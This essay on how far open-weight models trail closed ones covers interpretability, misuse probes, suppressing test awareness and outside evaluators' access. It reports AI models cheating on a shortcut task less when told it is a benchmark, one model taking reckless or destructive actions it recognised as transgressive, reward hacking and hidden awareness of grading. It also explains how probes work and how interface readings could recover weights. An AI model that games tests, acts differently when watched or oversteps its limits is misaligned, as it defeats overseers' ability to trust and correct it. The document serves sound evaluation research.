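Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the capability of open-weight and closed models using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

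The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. It was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. The lag also depends on the choice of models and tests. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. It also found a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, and Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for tests whose questions are public.

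Few internal experiments use the best open-weight models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers in 2024. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25 percent. Much of the newer steering evidence comes from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Models that fit on modest hardware trail the top model by more than the best open-weight models do. In September, the best open-weight model that could run on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware.

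Some results apply to models of any size. For example, temperature can't change the ranking of tokens in any model that uses softmax. Methods often carry over as well. Averaging activations produced working emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, much as it had produced steering vectors in small open-weight models. Exact layers, strengths and success rates are much less likely to carry over, because they already differ between open-weight models of similar size.

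Behaviour can also differ between versions of the same company's model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (LessWrong, 2026), peralice gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Half of the prompts began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

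The comparison took a couple of days and used one task, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. Still, Kimi K3.1 Pro has about the same capability score as Fable 5.1. Someone studying a model at that level could have concluded that such a line hardly matters, and would have been wrong about the next closed model.

### Watching for misuse and bad habits

Developers can inspect and steer the internals of their own closed models. For example, a misuse probe reads the model's activations while it processes a request and raises an alarm if they extend too far along a learned direction, such as one that represents help with cyberattacks.

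Such a probe adds almost no computation to running the model. With a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, a linear probe takes 8,192 multiplications per token, while a model with 70 billion weights takes about 70 billion. A classifier that reads the text is a second model that has to process the whole conversation again.

Because misuse is rare, a probe has limited use on its own. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Out of a million requests, it would flag 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. It would be better at choosing requests for a slower, more careful check than at deciding which ones to block.

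Anthropic also planned to steer a model while customers were using it. The company announced in the system card for Claude Fable 5, its report on the model's testing and safety, that in a narrow set of cases it would alter requests and use steering, without telling the user, to avoid helping with the development of frontier models. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after strong criticism, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and now visibly passes such requests to Claude Opus 4.8. A customer who saw only the model's text would have had trouble telling a secretly steered model from one that was bad at the task.

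While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and checked them for sparse-autoencoder features related to deception, distress, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (gaming the scoring system). This account comes from *Section 4b*, part of a set of notes on the model's system card.

The autoencoder read a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, and its features had labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", according to *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes. To find the features that affected a particular output, Anthropic used gradient attribution, which in its basic form calculates

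estimated effect = the feature's activity × the change in output per unit of activity

This estimates the effect of switching the feature off, without a separate run for every feature. The estimate can be inaccurate when the output doesn't change in proportion to the feature's activity, so the most important features still need a direct test.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic concluded from its interpretability work that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If Anthropic based that conclusion on which features were active, it depends on whether those features were labeled correctly.

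### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

A safety test is much less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Developers with internal access can look for signs of this recognition that never appear in the model's text.

An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the awareness to a specific choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

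These figures come from Anthropic's system card, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether evaluation awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The test would exaggerate the danger if the model broke a rule because it believed nothing was at stake, and would hide the danger if the model followed the rule because it expected to be watched.

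Steering can help answer this question. A suppression experiment might work as follows:

1. Compare activations from safety tests with activations from ordinary use, and find a direction that separates them.
2. Run the safety tests normally and count how often the model misbehaves.
3. Run them again while a hook removes that direction.
4. Run them a third time with a random change of the same size.

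Suppose the model misbehaves in 2 percent of normal runs, 3 percent of runs with the random change, and 9 percent of runs without the awareness direction. About 6 of the 7 percentage points of increase would then come from removing that direction rather than from disturbing the network.

Anthropic suppressed internal signs of test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview to see whether its behaviour changed, as Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that test awareness had so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

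The effect can also vary with the kind of task. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports hidden awareness of being graded in about 24 percent of training episodes in coding tasks especially prone to gaming the grader. When this happened, the model presented its work differently, for example with more hedges, but the code itself was unaffected. Almost none of this awareness appeared in the model's text, so someone reading only the transcripts would have missed it.

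If suppressing the direction doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may still recognise the test through another direction. If the behaviour does change, the direction may track only artificial wording, as Šekrst and Geld warned. Repeating the experiment with more realistic tests would help distinguish these explanations.

Outsiders who can only send text can tell a model that it is being tested, as peralice did, but they have no comparable way to remove a suspicion it already has.

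### The dispute over outside evaluators

Companies let outsiders test some models before release. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and the developer decides how much more to allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes their access to internals as "currently highly limited".

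Charnock and colleagues argue that text alone is not enough for a rigorous audit because evaluators can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts. They may miss a dangerous ability that appears only with unusual wording, or a backdoor that only a secret phrase triggers. With access to activations, they can look for internal states that lead to harmful behaviour without first finding a prompt that produces those states. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that refusals normally hide. Outsiders can also check a company's published claims themselves.

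However, internal tests can overstate a danger. Mishra and colleagues proved that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce exactly. A harmful reply from a steered model is therefore a reason to look for a prompt that produces the same reply, but it doesn't prove that an ordinary customer could get it. Internal tools also don't always help. AI agents equipped with them were no better at predicting how Gemma-3-27B would respond to changed prompts.

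Giving evaluators more access increases a company's risk of losing trade secrets. Evaluators who work for several developers could carry knowledge from one to another, even without meaning to. If details of how evaluators got past a safety classifier leaked, they could help attackers. Supervising the evaluators also takes staff time and can delay a release.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks. Evaluators could work at a company's offices or through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers, using temporary accounts that log their activity. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest closed-model companies could adopt a system like NDIF for this purpose.

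Keeping the files on a server doesn't fully protect the weights, though. Suppose an interface lets users set the input x of a matrix W and read the output, Wx + b. An input of all zeros returns b. An input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere returns b plus one column of W. The last matrix in one of GPT-2's feed-forward parts has 3,072 inputs, so 3,073 readings would recover both W and b. A company could reduce this risk by limiting the number of requests and returning probe scores or test results instead of raw activations, but evaluators would then have less freedom to design their own methods.

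European rules leave much of this open. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues propose matching the level of access to the size of the change in a model:

| Situation | Proposed access |
|---|---|
| Minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | black-box |
| Significant jump in capability | grey-box |
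| Step change in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluation | white-box |

Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough for basic prompting and existing benchmarks, but it leaves little time to collect activations, train probes and check whether a steering result holds up. White-box access would therefore be of limited use without a longer evaluation.
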